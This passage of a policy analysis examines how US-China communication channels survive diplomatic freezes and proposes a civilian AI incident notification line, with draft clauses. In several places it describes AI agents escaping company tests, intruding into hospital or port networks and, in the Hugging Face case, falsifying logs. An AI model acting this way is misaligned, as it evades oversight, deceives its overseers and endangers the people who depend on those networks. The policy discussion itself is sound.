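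Crews may not have followed them. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. The freeze cannot explain all of these, because the count begins almost a year before Pelosi's visit. American officials reported fewer such intercepts after Biden and Xi met that November, months before the working group resumed. The pilots probably changed their behaviour because of an order from the top, and the specialists' meetings probably had little effect.

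Written rules can therefore survive a freeze even while people ignore them. An AI version would face the same risk but would still be useful. It could commit each government to have companies keep their logs for a fixed period after an alert, to state whether the system is still running, and to ask before treating an intrusion as an attack. When talks resumed, specialists would have a standard for judging what had happened in the meantime, as the officers did in Qingdao.

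### The cyber working group of 2013–14

The United States and China also had a working group on cybersecurity, a subject much closer to AI. Secretary of State John Kerry announced it in Beijing in April 2013, and the group, led by diplomats, first met in Washington that July. American officials mainly wanted to discuss the theft of companies' trade secrets. Chinese officials had a strong complaint of their own, because Edward Snowden had just revealed the extent of American electronic spying.

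On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five PLA officers for hacking into American companies and a trade union. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of lacking sincerity and suspended the working group the same day, and the group never met again.

In September 2015, with the Obama administration threatening sanctions, the two presidents promised that neither government would knowingly support the theft of business secrets by computer. They also created a replacement, a dialogue between ministers on cybercrime, which first met that December, more than eighteen months after the suspension. It met twice more in 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with another body, which met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed. Kimmel calls the 2015 promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on a government's intent and neither government trusted the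 other to judge that.

Taiwan played no part in this dispute. Beijing retaliated in cyber talks, the field where it felt accused. Military contacts largely continued, even though the men charged were soldiers and the cyber group was a civilian body. The Chinese navy joined the American-led RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii for the first time that summer, and the two defence ministries signed the encounter rules in November.

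The obvious AI equivalent would be sanctions over distillation or an indictment of Chinese engineers for stealing a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained system). An exemption for Taiwan crises would not help in either case. Keeping accusations of state hacking out of the working group's business would help more, although specialists often cannot tell in the first days whether a state is behind an intrusion.

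The cyber group also seems to have had no published agreement of its own, so its successors had to start with new terms. The MMCA, by contrast, resumed in 2024 under its 1998 text. The SI Dialogue currently resembles the cyber group because it rests on a few sentences in two summit statements.

### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose the fullest AI version of the MMCA. Their paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Their dialogue would have four functions:

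- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

A coordinating group would direct the work, filling the role of the annual meeting under the MMCA. Specially appointed representatives would lead the group, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, where the secretaries of State and the Treasury co-chaired the American side. Subgroups with designated lead agencies would do the detailed work. They would cover military and civilian matters, and their members would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the arrangement in phases.

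Military AI in the physical world would mostly stay with existing defence channels, including the MMCA, which the two militaries would adapt. If an American drone boat swerved towards a Chinese destroyer, for instance, the officers who already review encounters between ships would be well placed to discuss it. The new dialogue would handle incidents such as an AI agent entering a hospital network.

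*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS proposal by Elmgren and Koh, offers a starting point for the definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. The Hugging Face intrusion might not meet this high threshold, although it is the kind of event that a foreign government could misread.

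Kimmel would start smaller, with a working group on one or two subjects that first exchanges information that is easy to share and takes on more as it succeeds. When he combined his respondents' scores for feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, controls on models used in biology, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk. CNAS (2024) called for regular, structured contact on AI in April 2024, after the leaders' promise of talks had produced little progress, but the Geneva meeting a few weeks later did not establish it.

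### Whether regular, narrow and useful talks last

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and offers both sides practical or strategic value. The MMCA supports this over the long term, since it has existed for 28 years and has come back in the same form after every interruption. The claim is much weaker if it means that the dialogue will keep meeting through a crisis. China stopped MMCA meetings or let them slip in 2007, 2010 and 2022, even though the MMCA had a yearly schedule and a narrow subject.

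The third condition probably failed in those years, because American officers wanted the talks more than Chinese officers did. The PLA's search for servicemen missing since the Korean War, which the Pentagon paid for, met all three conditions and continued through three freezes. Regular meetings and a narrow subject seem to make a dialogue easier to restart, but whether it stops seems to depend more on its value to China.

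An incident dialogue may have an advantage here over general talks about AI risk. China loses little by giving up an exchange of views, but its own regulators cannot tell it that an American agent has just entered a Chinese network. Elmgren and Koh see signs that Beijing takes the danger seriously. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of technology slipping out of control. Elmgren and Koh argue that if both governments expect to benefit, neither will withhold the channel to extract concessions. That argument is persuasive for warnings, which either country might need at any time, but less so for general talks about safety.

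The proposal fits its own second condition poorly. With four functions, military and civilian subgroups and a role for industry, it would be much broader than the MMCA, and each subgroup would give the two governments another subject to disagree about. Phasing in the parts would reduce this danger if an early part could keep working when a later one stalled. The two governments could sign a separate short text for each part, so that suspending the military subgroup would not affect the incident form.

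### Work that needs no meeting

A freeze stops meetings first, so an AI group would survive better if some of its work didn't require them. The simplest example is a shared form for reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses nine case studies to identify seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether it covers near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

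Washington and Beijing would find some features of the maritime safety model easy to adopt. The goal would be to prevent a misreading, and reporting between the governments would have to be voluntary because nobody could enforce it. Including near misses would be harder, because each report would reveal a weakness in a system. But a form that covered only serious harm might go unused for years, and the staff would forget how to handle it. Near-miss reports would give them practice. The American form could describe an agent's behaviour without naming the company that built it, which would give the company less reason to hide the event from its own government.

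The steps that follow a report matter most during a freeze. The form could require the recipient only to confirm receipt, and give it the right to one round of written questions. Neither step would commit a government to talks. For the rest of the form, Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing work, including the OECD's framework, the AI Incident Database and a classification of AI harms from Georgetown University.

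A contact list would be useful only if both sides kept it current. The last gap between MMCA working group meetings was more than 27 months, long enough for many of the people listed to change jobs. The list should therefore name posts rather than people, with a deputy for each, and the two sides should exchange corrections on fixed dates. China might resist even this. UDN reports that it did not disclose who represented the PLA in Shanghai in November 2026, while the American command said which of its services had sent officers. Beijing might accept a numbered duty desk with a working address more easily than a list of officials.

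The group could also exchange papers. If it had chosen the Hugging Face intrusion as a case study at its last meeting before a freeze, each team could write ten pages on how its own companies and agencies would have detected and contained the agents, and send them by an agreed date whether or not the next meeting took place. The Korean War search worked in much this way, but that is only one precedent, and its subject was harmless. In a serious crisis, a Chinese ministry could order its staff to stop writing. But a paper involves no visit, photograph or handshake, so Beijing would gain less by publicly stopping the exchange than by cancelling a meeting.

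### Host and staff

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run an incident channel because they think military institutions are especially sensitive to political shocks. But a civilian host offers less protection than they suggest. In August 2022 Beijing cut civilian as well as military work, and in 2014 it suspended a diplomat-led cyber group while its navy still sailed with the Americans.

A stronger reason for a civilian working group is that the relevant people are civilians. Private companies build the most advanced models, and the officials who test them work in civilian agencies. An officer on the Chinese general staff would need someone else to interpret an American server log. Military AI could stay with the military channels, so that suspending those channels would leave the civilian incident form in place.

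Choosing the agency is difficult because none has everything the job requires. On the American side alone, Asia Society lists nine bodies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and is the government's main contact with the companies that build them. The State Department's counterpart would be China's foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, which assesses models before their release. A diplomat could direct the American office, with someone from CAISI as deputy. The State Department already runs the American centre for nuclear notifications similarly, with a serving officer as deputy director. Elmgren and Koh also consider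 letting the Cyberspace Administration lead on the Chinese side, so that messages would reach engineers sooner.

The Treasury, which leads the dialogue for now, is deeply involved in the dispute over chips. The Commerce Department issued the November restrictions on AI chips, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote them, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report. The Treasury therefore has more influence over chips than its formal powers suggest, and Chinese negotiators have good reason to raise chips with it whenever AI comes up. If Bessent and He kept responsibility for the dialogue but left the daily work to State, CAISI and their Chinese counterparts, a quarrel over chips might delay a meeting without cutting off contact between the duty desks.

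Engineers in a working group may agree to something their governments will not accept, or reveal too much. Diplomats tend to repeat official positions, and few could tell whether an AI agent's behaviour was an accident. Brookings recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, and recommends keeping export controls off the agenda.

The MMCA already does this, with an admiral or general to lead and operators to explain what happens at sea. In Qingdao in 2024, the heads of delegation were Major General Jay Bargeron, the Indo-Pacific Command's director of strategic planning and policy, and Rear Admiral Wang Qiang, a senior officer on the Chinese navy's staff, according to the South China Morning Post. Both were senior enough to speak for their commands but not prominent enough to turn the meeting into a political event. An AI group could look for people of similar standing,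 such as the deputy head of a testing agency. A cabinet secretary would bring more authority but also make the meeting a better target for a freeze.

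## Hotlines, advance notices and agreed exemptions

A working group can study an incident months later, but someone has to receive the first warning within hours. Washington and Beijing opened a direct telephone line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In several emergencies since then, American officials could not reach anyone in China who would talk to them.

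### Calls that nobody took

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, had been an admiral during the 1996 crisis and had wished then for a Chinese officer's telephone number. In 2001 he had numbers to call, but about twelve hours passed before a Chinese official would discuss the collision with him. By then the plane's crew were in Chinese custody. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later complained that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when an issue was very difficult. The Chinese officials may have had no instructions. Their leaders had not yet settled on an account of the collision, and a junior official who gave his own would have been taking a serious risk.

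China's silence in February 2023 was more deliberate. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's failed call, which Kimmel recounts, came on 4 February, the day an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon. Five days later, China's defence ministry said it had refused the call because the Americans, by using force, had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

That refusal probably broke no rule. Eight years earlier, the two militaries had agreed on voluntary procedures for crisis calls in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). The side that wants a call should normally give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it can ask without warning. The other side should answer in writing within 24 hours and may decline. If the person requested is unavailable, either side can propose someone else, including someone of lower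 rank.

The mechanism also provides for a yearly review, at which officials should discuss the circumstances of every proposed call. The review falls under the DPCT, the defence talks that Beijing had cancelled six months before the balloon crossed the United States. The freeze therefore removed the meeting at which American officers could have asked why China had refused the call.

Beijing's hotline with Taipei lasted less than six months. Xi Jinping and Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, discussed the idea when they met in Singapore in November 2015, and on 30 December the heads of the two offices for cross-strait affairs held their first call. In May 2016 Tsai Ing-wen succeeded Ma and declined to endorse Beijing's formula that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China. By late June, Beijing had announced that it had stopped using the official channels with Taipei.

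About a week later, on 1 July, a Taiwanese warship mistakenly fired an anti-ship missile during a drill. It flew towards the mainland and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain. Taipei said it had sent word to Beijing, but the two senior officials no longer had a hotline on which to discuss the incident. Beijing publicly demanded an explanation. The missile fell well short of the mainland, but if it hadn't, the lack of a hotline might have mattered a great deal.

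Chinese officers do sometimes answer US calls. In October 2020, the South China Morning Post reported rumours that the Trump administration might attack islands that China claims. On 30 October, a few days before the US presidential election, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Li took both calls, perhaps because Milley was offering information that Beijing badly wanted. In 2023, by contrast, Beijing would have gained little from talking to Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, and would have seemed to forgive the US for shooting down its balloon.

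### The objection to crisis lines

Chinese officials have a principled argument against crisis lines as well as tactical reasons for ignoring them. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, made the argument at a conference in Singapore in June 2023, saying that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. He also advised other countries to mind their own business. On this view, an American captain who knows that a phone call can keep a collision from turning into a war will sail closer than he otherwise would. American officials who have heard the argument from the PLA often recall a comparison with giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

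The idea that crisis lines encourage American patrols is an example of what economists call moral hazard, a real effect in some fields. If it were right, the patrols should have become more cautious once the lines failed in the freeze that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit. Instead, a year into the freeze, China's defence ministry still listed American patrols as an obstacle to talks. This is only a rough test, because Washington may have expected the lines to return, but it gives the theory no support.

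Austin had made the American case at the same conference the day before Li spoke, saying that dialogue was a necessity, not a reward, and that any time was the right time for defence leaders to talk. He was also "deeply concerned" that China would not engage more seriously on crisis management, according to Breaking Defense (2024). When the DPCT resumed, an American official said that open lines were important for keeping competition from veering into conflict (Pentagon, 2024). The American case assumes that the ships will be there anyway, which Beijing disputes.

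Opinion in China is less uniform than Li's speech suggests. Global Times (2020) reported that Chinese observers feared the crisis mechanisms had lapsed and warned that an encounter at sea could end in disaster if either side ignored the rules. In November 2026, it quoted the military commentator Song Zhongping as saying that better hotlines would help to keep the peace. Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, Global Times (2026) reported.

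### Notices that kept arriving

China suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later, on 25 September, it fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. Beijing told Washington beforehand, and a Pentagon spokeswoman welcomed the notice as a way to prevent misperception. No agreement between the two governments required this notice. China chose whom to tell, and Japan said it had received no notice of a missile test, only a navigational warning about falling space debris.

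American officials had wanted regular notice of missile launches, and the suspended talks would have been a natural place to negotiate this. Beijing refused to negotiate, but then voluntarily gave notice of a missile launch over the Pacific. It had good reason to, because an unexplained missile could have alarmed the United States, the country best able to retaliate.

Under a formal 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan each promise not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of those installations every 1 January. They have done so every year since 1992, including during the long military standoff of 2001–02. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India retaliated, and Pakistan responded by reserving the right to put all its agreements with India on hold. The two countries fought for four days in May, but their diplomats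 still exchanged the lists on 1 January 2026. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are complete.

In a third case, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and US long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023 and ended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. It kept sending notices of long-range missile launches because the separate 1988 agreement covered them. In November 2024, Russia used the same notification centres to warn Washington about thirty minutes before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow said it had no duty to give warning of a missile of that range.

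These notices differed legally, since one came without any agreement and another went further than its agreement required. A binding treaty can fare worse. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, divides six rivers between India and Pakistan and provides for a permanent commission and regular exchanges of data. It survived three wars, but the day after the Pahalgam attack, India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for terrorism. The treaty doesn't allow this and remains in force until the two governments replace it with another treaty, but India stopped cooperating anyway and Pakistan could do little about it.

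India gave up the treaty and kept the lists because only the treaty gave it leverage. Pakistan's farms depend on the rivers, so withholding cooperation on water hurts Pakistan far more than India. Withholding a list of nuclear sites would hurt both, since each country wants the other's pilots to know where not to bomb. Even on water, India made an exception in August 2025, when it warned Pakistan of likely flooding on the Tawi river. It sent the warning through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commission and called it a humanitarian step.

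### Why a notice may pass when a call does not

A hotline call requires someone senior to speak before knowing what their government wants to say. Whoever answers may have to respond to a question, concede a fact or listen to a complaint, and the other side can tell the press that the conversation took place. Officers in China's system are unlikely to improvise on a sensitive matter, so the easiest course for them is not to answer.

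A notice is much easier to receive than a hotline call. A duty officer can log it and pass it up without anyone having to decide that day whether relations are good enough for a conversation. The sender also gives up little, because it writes the text in advance and usually wants the other side to have it. China had a reason to send notice of its test whatever it thought of American policy on Taiwan, because it did not want the Pentagon to mistake the test for an attack.

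The comparison with AI is partly encouraging. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, Washington would have the same reason to explain that no attack was under way. But governments know about missile tests weeks ahead and aren't ashamed of them, whereas an AI incident comes without warning and embarrasses the government that has to report it.

India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance in March 2022 is a closer parallel. The missile carried no explosive and killed nobody. India had a military hotline to Pakistan but did not promptly use it to explain, and Pakistan announced the incident before India publicly admitted it two days after the launch. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of missile tests, but that agreement covers only planned flights of ballistic missiles. Officials could likewise hesitate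 to report an AI accident, and an AI agreement's definitions could leave out the system that caused it.

Hotline calls can work even during a war. The Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations speak on their hotline nearly every week about small matters. On 10 May 2025 the Pakistani director used it to call his Indian counterpart, and the two agreed to stop the fighting. It probably helped that both men's staff were used to the line.

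### The memorandum of 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington, a Chinese release said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible and continue to search for the remains of American soldiers in China, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* points out that the American statements on the summit did not mention the memorandum.

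The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international military cooperation. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly in a crisis.

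China's defence ministry counted the November meeting of the Crisis Communications Working Group as the group's fourth, and is almost certainly right. A Pentagon release that LatestLY (2020) quotes dates the first meeting to 28 and 29 October 2020, and the American release of 2026 calls the group "annual". Diário de Notícias and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* both call the November meeting the first, and Diário de Notícias says the group came out of the September summit. UA.News also says, correctly, that it was the first meeting since the September announcement, which may be how the mistake began.

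Although described as annual, the group has met only four times in six years. In May 2024 Austin was still welcoming plans to convene it by the end of that year, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The United States still wants more military contacts. Its delegation repeated its support for a wider range of them at the DPCT in December 2025, the mon​th in which Trump approved the $11.1 billion arms sale, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

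By November 2026 the two sides had partly switched roles. According to UDN, sources told the South China Morning Post that Beijing seemed to want the memorandum finished, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover. One source said the Americans could not settle how far to cooperate with China. A Chinese analyst in the same report said the existing working groups were too junior, and were suited to close encounters between ships or aircraft but not to a confrontation over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

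That gap has narrowed slightly. Around the start of September, Admiral Samuel Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang leads the Eastern Theatre Command, whose forces face Taiwan, so the two might need to speak during a blockade. Paparo's last talk at that level, two years earlier, had been with the head of the Southern Theatre Command.

Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reports that, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, neither government had announced signing the military memorandum or published its procedures, who would activate the channels, or each side's duties. The presidents then agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to Digi24's *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului*, which relays a Reuters report. The memorandum may become part of that plan, but no public account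 says that the memorandum would cover AI. Including an AI warning line in a military memorandum would also be risky, because Beijing has often cut military contacts first.

### A draft exemption for AI incidents

The clauses below are illustrative, and neither government has proposed them. They assume a short standalone agreement, separate from the SI Dialogue and any military text, with a civilian duty desk in each capital.

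A blockade is the hard case. Suppose Chinese ships have closed the sea routes to Taiwan and American warships are approaching. An AI agent running on an American company's model then breaks into the computers of a container port in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite the island.

> *Incidents.* Each government will notify the other when it has reason to believe that an AI system made or run in its country has entered a computer network in the other country without permission, and that no government directed it to do so.

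This clause clearly applies if the agent escaped from a company's test, but not if the US military sent it. No wording would help in the second case, because armed forces do not announce their own secret operations. But a notice system gives meaning to silence. If Washington has promptly reported three accidents and says nothing about the port, Chinese officers may conclude that this intrusion is an attack. They could be wrong, since the company may not have noticed that its agent is missing. Officers under pressure would draw this inference even if the agreement stated that silence proves nothing. It would help more than such a statement to let the Chinese desk ask whether Washington knows of an accident, with "we are checking" as an acceptable answer.

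A second problem is that the words "in the other country" leave unclear whether Taiwan is covered. If the agent enters a port in Taiwan instead, Beijing could demand a notice and accuse Washington of a violation when none came. China would never sign a text that excluded Taiwan by name. The two governments have accepted ambiguous language about the island since the 1970s, and they would probably have to do so here and accept a dispute over such a case.

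> *Senders.* The duty desks will send and receive all notices. The officer on duty may send a first notice without further approval.

During a blockade, the White House would understandably want to approve every message to Beijing, but this could delay a notice by a day. American officials also have personal reasons for caution. When Milley's calls to Li became public in 2021, some Republicans accused him of treason, although he testified that defence officials had known of the calls. A duty officer who told China about a flaw in an American system while American ships were in danger could expect a harsher reaction. It is also hard to imagine China letting its officers send notices without approval. A weaker clause, requiring a named deputy to approve or reject a notice within an hour, might be more likely to survive.

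> *Timing.* The sender will give a first notice within six hours of learning of an incident, even if it does not have all the facts. The recipient will confirm receipt within one hour and owes no other reply.

The 2015 rules for the Defense Telephone Link allow 24 hours just to accept or refuse a call, by which time an agent could have stopped every crane in the port. Six hours is a compromise, but facts reported that early may be wrong. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs. If an agent did the same in the port, an American officer could unknowingly pass on a false account, and Chinese engineers who caught the error might take it for a lie. The first notice should therefore contain only what the sender has checked, mark everything else as unknown, and allow corrections.

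The deadline would run from when the government learns of the incident, so a company's lawyers could delay reporting it. Only a domestic reporting law can prevent this delay.

> Sending a notice is not an admission of fault. Both governments will keep the notice confidential. The recipient may still protect its networks however it chooses.

The 2001 collision shows why a disagreement about fault should not hold up a message. China wanted an apology before it would release the EP-3's crew. It took eleven days to find the wording that got them home, a letter signed by the ambassador saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. In the blockade, a crane that the agent controls might kill dock workers, and Beijing would be under great pressure to publish the American notice as a confession. The clause could not prevent that or bind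 a court, so the company might still face a lawsuit in which its own government's notice was evidence. Without the sentence on the recipient's freedom, the sender could use a notice to delay a justified defence.

> *Tests.* The desks will exchange a marked test message every week. If a test goes unanswered for two days, the sender will tell its own leaders that the line may be closed.

Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour. For the US–China line, a weekly message would be enough to keep two small offices in practice. The tests would be most useful at the start of the blockade. If the Chinese desk stopped confirming them, Washington would know before the port incident that it needed another route, such as an embassy or a third government. The drawback is that Beijing would get an easy new way to show displeasure each week, but that would be better than Washington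 discovering on the day of an intrusion that nobody had staffed the desk since the spring.

> *Continuity.* Neither government will suspend notices, tests or confirmations because of a dispute about another matter. These duties continue during an armed conflict. Either government may leave the agreement on one year's notice.

The weakest phrase in this exemption is "another matter", because Beijing could argue that the blockade, the warships and an American agent in a Fujian port are all one matter. Replacing the phrase with "for any reason" would close the gap, but each government would have to promise to keep exchanging messages with an enemy in wartime. The Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations exchanged messages during their countries' war in 2025, but that war was brief and both sides wanted to end it.

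The clause would also bind Washington, but Congress could override it by refusing to fund the American desk. Since 2011, Congress has used spending laws to bar NASA from most direct cooperation with China. The one-year notice requirement is a lesson from the Indus treaty. A government that cannot lawfully leave an agreement may invent a way to ignore it immediately. If it can leave after a year's notice, it has a reason to announce its departure and keep the line open in the meantime, though it might still stop answering.

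### Whether Beijing should delink AI from Taiwan

Even well-drafted clauses would fail if China rejected the principle behind them. Shattuck argues that China should accept it, and that communication about AI and nuclear risk should be the first subject delinked from Taiwan. His evidence comes mostly from the Cold War. Richard Nixon deliberately practised linkage, threatening to cancel a summit with Moscow to make it reduce its support for North Vietnam. One of his diplomats, Llewellyn Thompson, disagreed and compared each negotiation to a separate spin of a roulette wheel. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev in effect took Thompson's side by separating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from a larger arms package, which made it possible to conclude the treaty.

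Shattuck also cites Bill Clinton, who tied China's trade status to its human rights record in 1993 and dropped the condition a year later without getting what he wanted. In both examples, the government that created the link removed it because it was losing more than it gained, not because the other side had explained the benefits of delinking. China will probably make the same calculation.

Shattuck believes that linkage is already hurting Beijing. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius, China boycotted its goods, but Lithuania found other markets, and in 2026 Beijing agreed to reopen its office there at a lower rank. The boycott also alerted the European Union to its dependence on China. Against Washington, however, linkage looked rather successful in 2026. The $14 billion arms package was still pending in late November, and analysts in Taipei thought the presidents' meetings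 were one reason. Given that result, Chinese leaders would see little need to give up linkage.

Beijing's stated position is that Washington must act before talks can take place. When China suspended the arms control talks in July 2024, its spokesman said that Washington must respect China's core interests and create the necessary conditions for dialogue. The foreign ministry had used nearly the same words in May 2023 to explain why China's defence minister would not meet Austin. At Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on the risks of AI and told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not say whether one request depended on the other.

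Beijing's position is consistent, because promising to keep a valuable channel open whatever Washington does would reduce the diplomatic consequences of the next US arms sale. But China itself needs incident warnings much more than it needs the rest of the AI dialogue, so Washington would do better to seek an exemption for notices alone. Trying to exempt the whole dialogue would probably prevent agreement on the narrower promise.

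Some Americans oppose a protected channel for the opposite reason, that it would protect China's misconduct. An attacker could send a notice saying that an agent had escaped, so that the defenders would treat a deliberate strike as an accident for the first few hours. Russia's warning before the strike on Dnipro shows that a notice can accompany an attack, though that notice was true. The best protection is for the recipient to act on what its own engineers see. A useful notice would also contain something they could check, such as when the sender will shut the agent down. If the agent is still running an hour after that time, the recipient has reason to doubt the sender's honesty or its control over the agent.

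A government could also use the line to find out which of its own intrusions the other side had detected, by asking whether the other side knew of an incident in a certain network. Limiting replies to a confirmation of receipt reduces this risk but makes the line less informative for honest users.

Concerns about leverage apply to the negotiations as well as the final agreement. Beijing could offer to exempt the incident line in return for a smaller arms package, then ask for a similar concession at each renewal. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that thinks Beijing gives up very little in talks and benefits from delay because it preserves the status quo. He considers such criticisms fair but does not think they make careful cooperation hopeless. Richard Weitz, in China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), is more sceptical, calling an AI incidents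 hotline "of questionable value" because earlier crisis lines between the two countries worked badly. The record of calls supports his view, but less strongly if the line carries written notices that nobody has to discuss.

The Chinese complaint that seat belts encourage reckless driving also applies to these notices. A notice that admits no fault might make American companies more careless with their agents, since each escape would require only a message without an apology. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for a yearly count of notices and a meeting to explain any increase. The meeting might not happen during a freeze, but the count would still exist.

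China could also keep an incident line open without signing an exemption. It sent the missile notice of September 2024 without an agreement and said nothing about delinking arms control from Taiwan. Washington could start the same way, by sending Beijing short notices of American AI accidents through its embassy and asking only for a receipt. Members of Congress would ask what the United States was getting in return. At first it would get only the receipts and a chance that Chinese officers would read the next notice before deciding what an intrusion meant.
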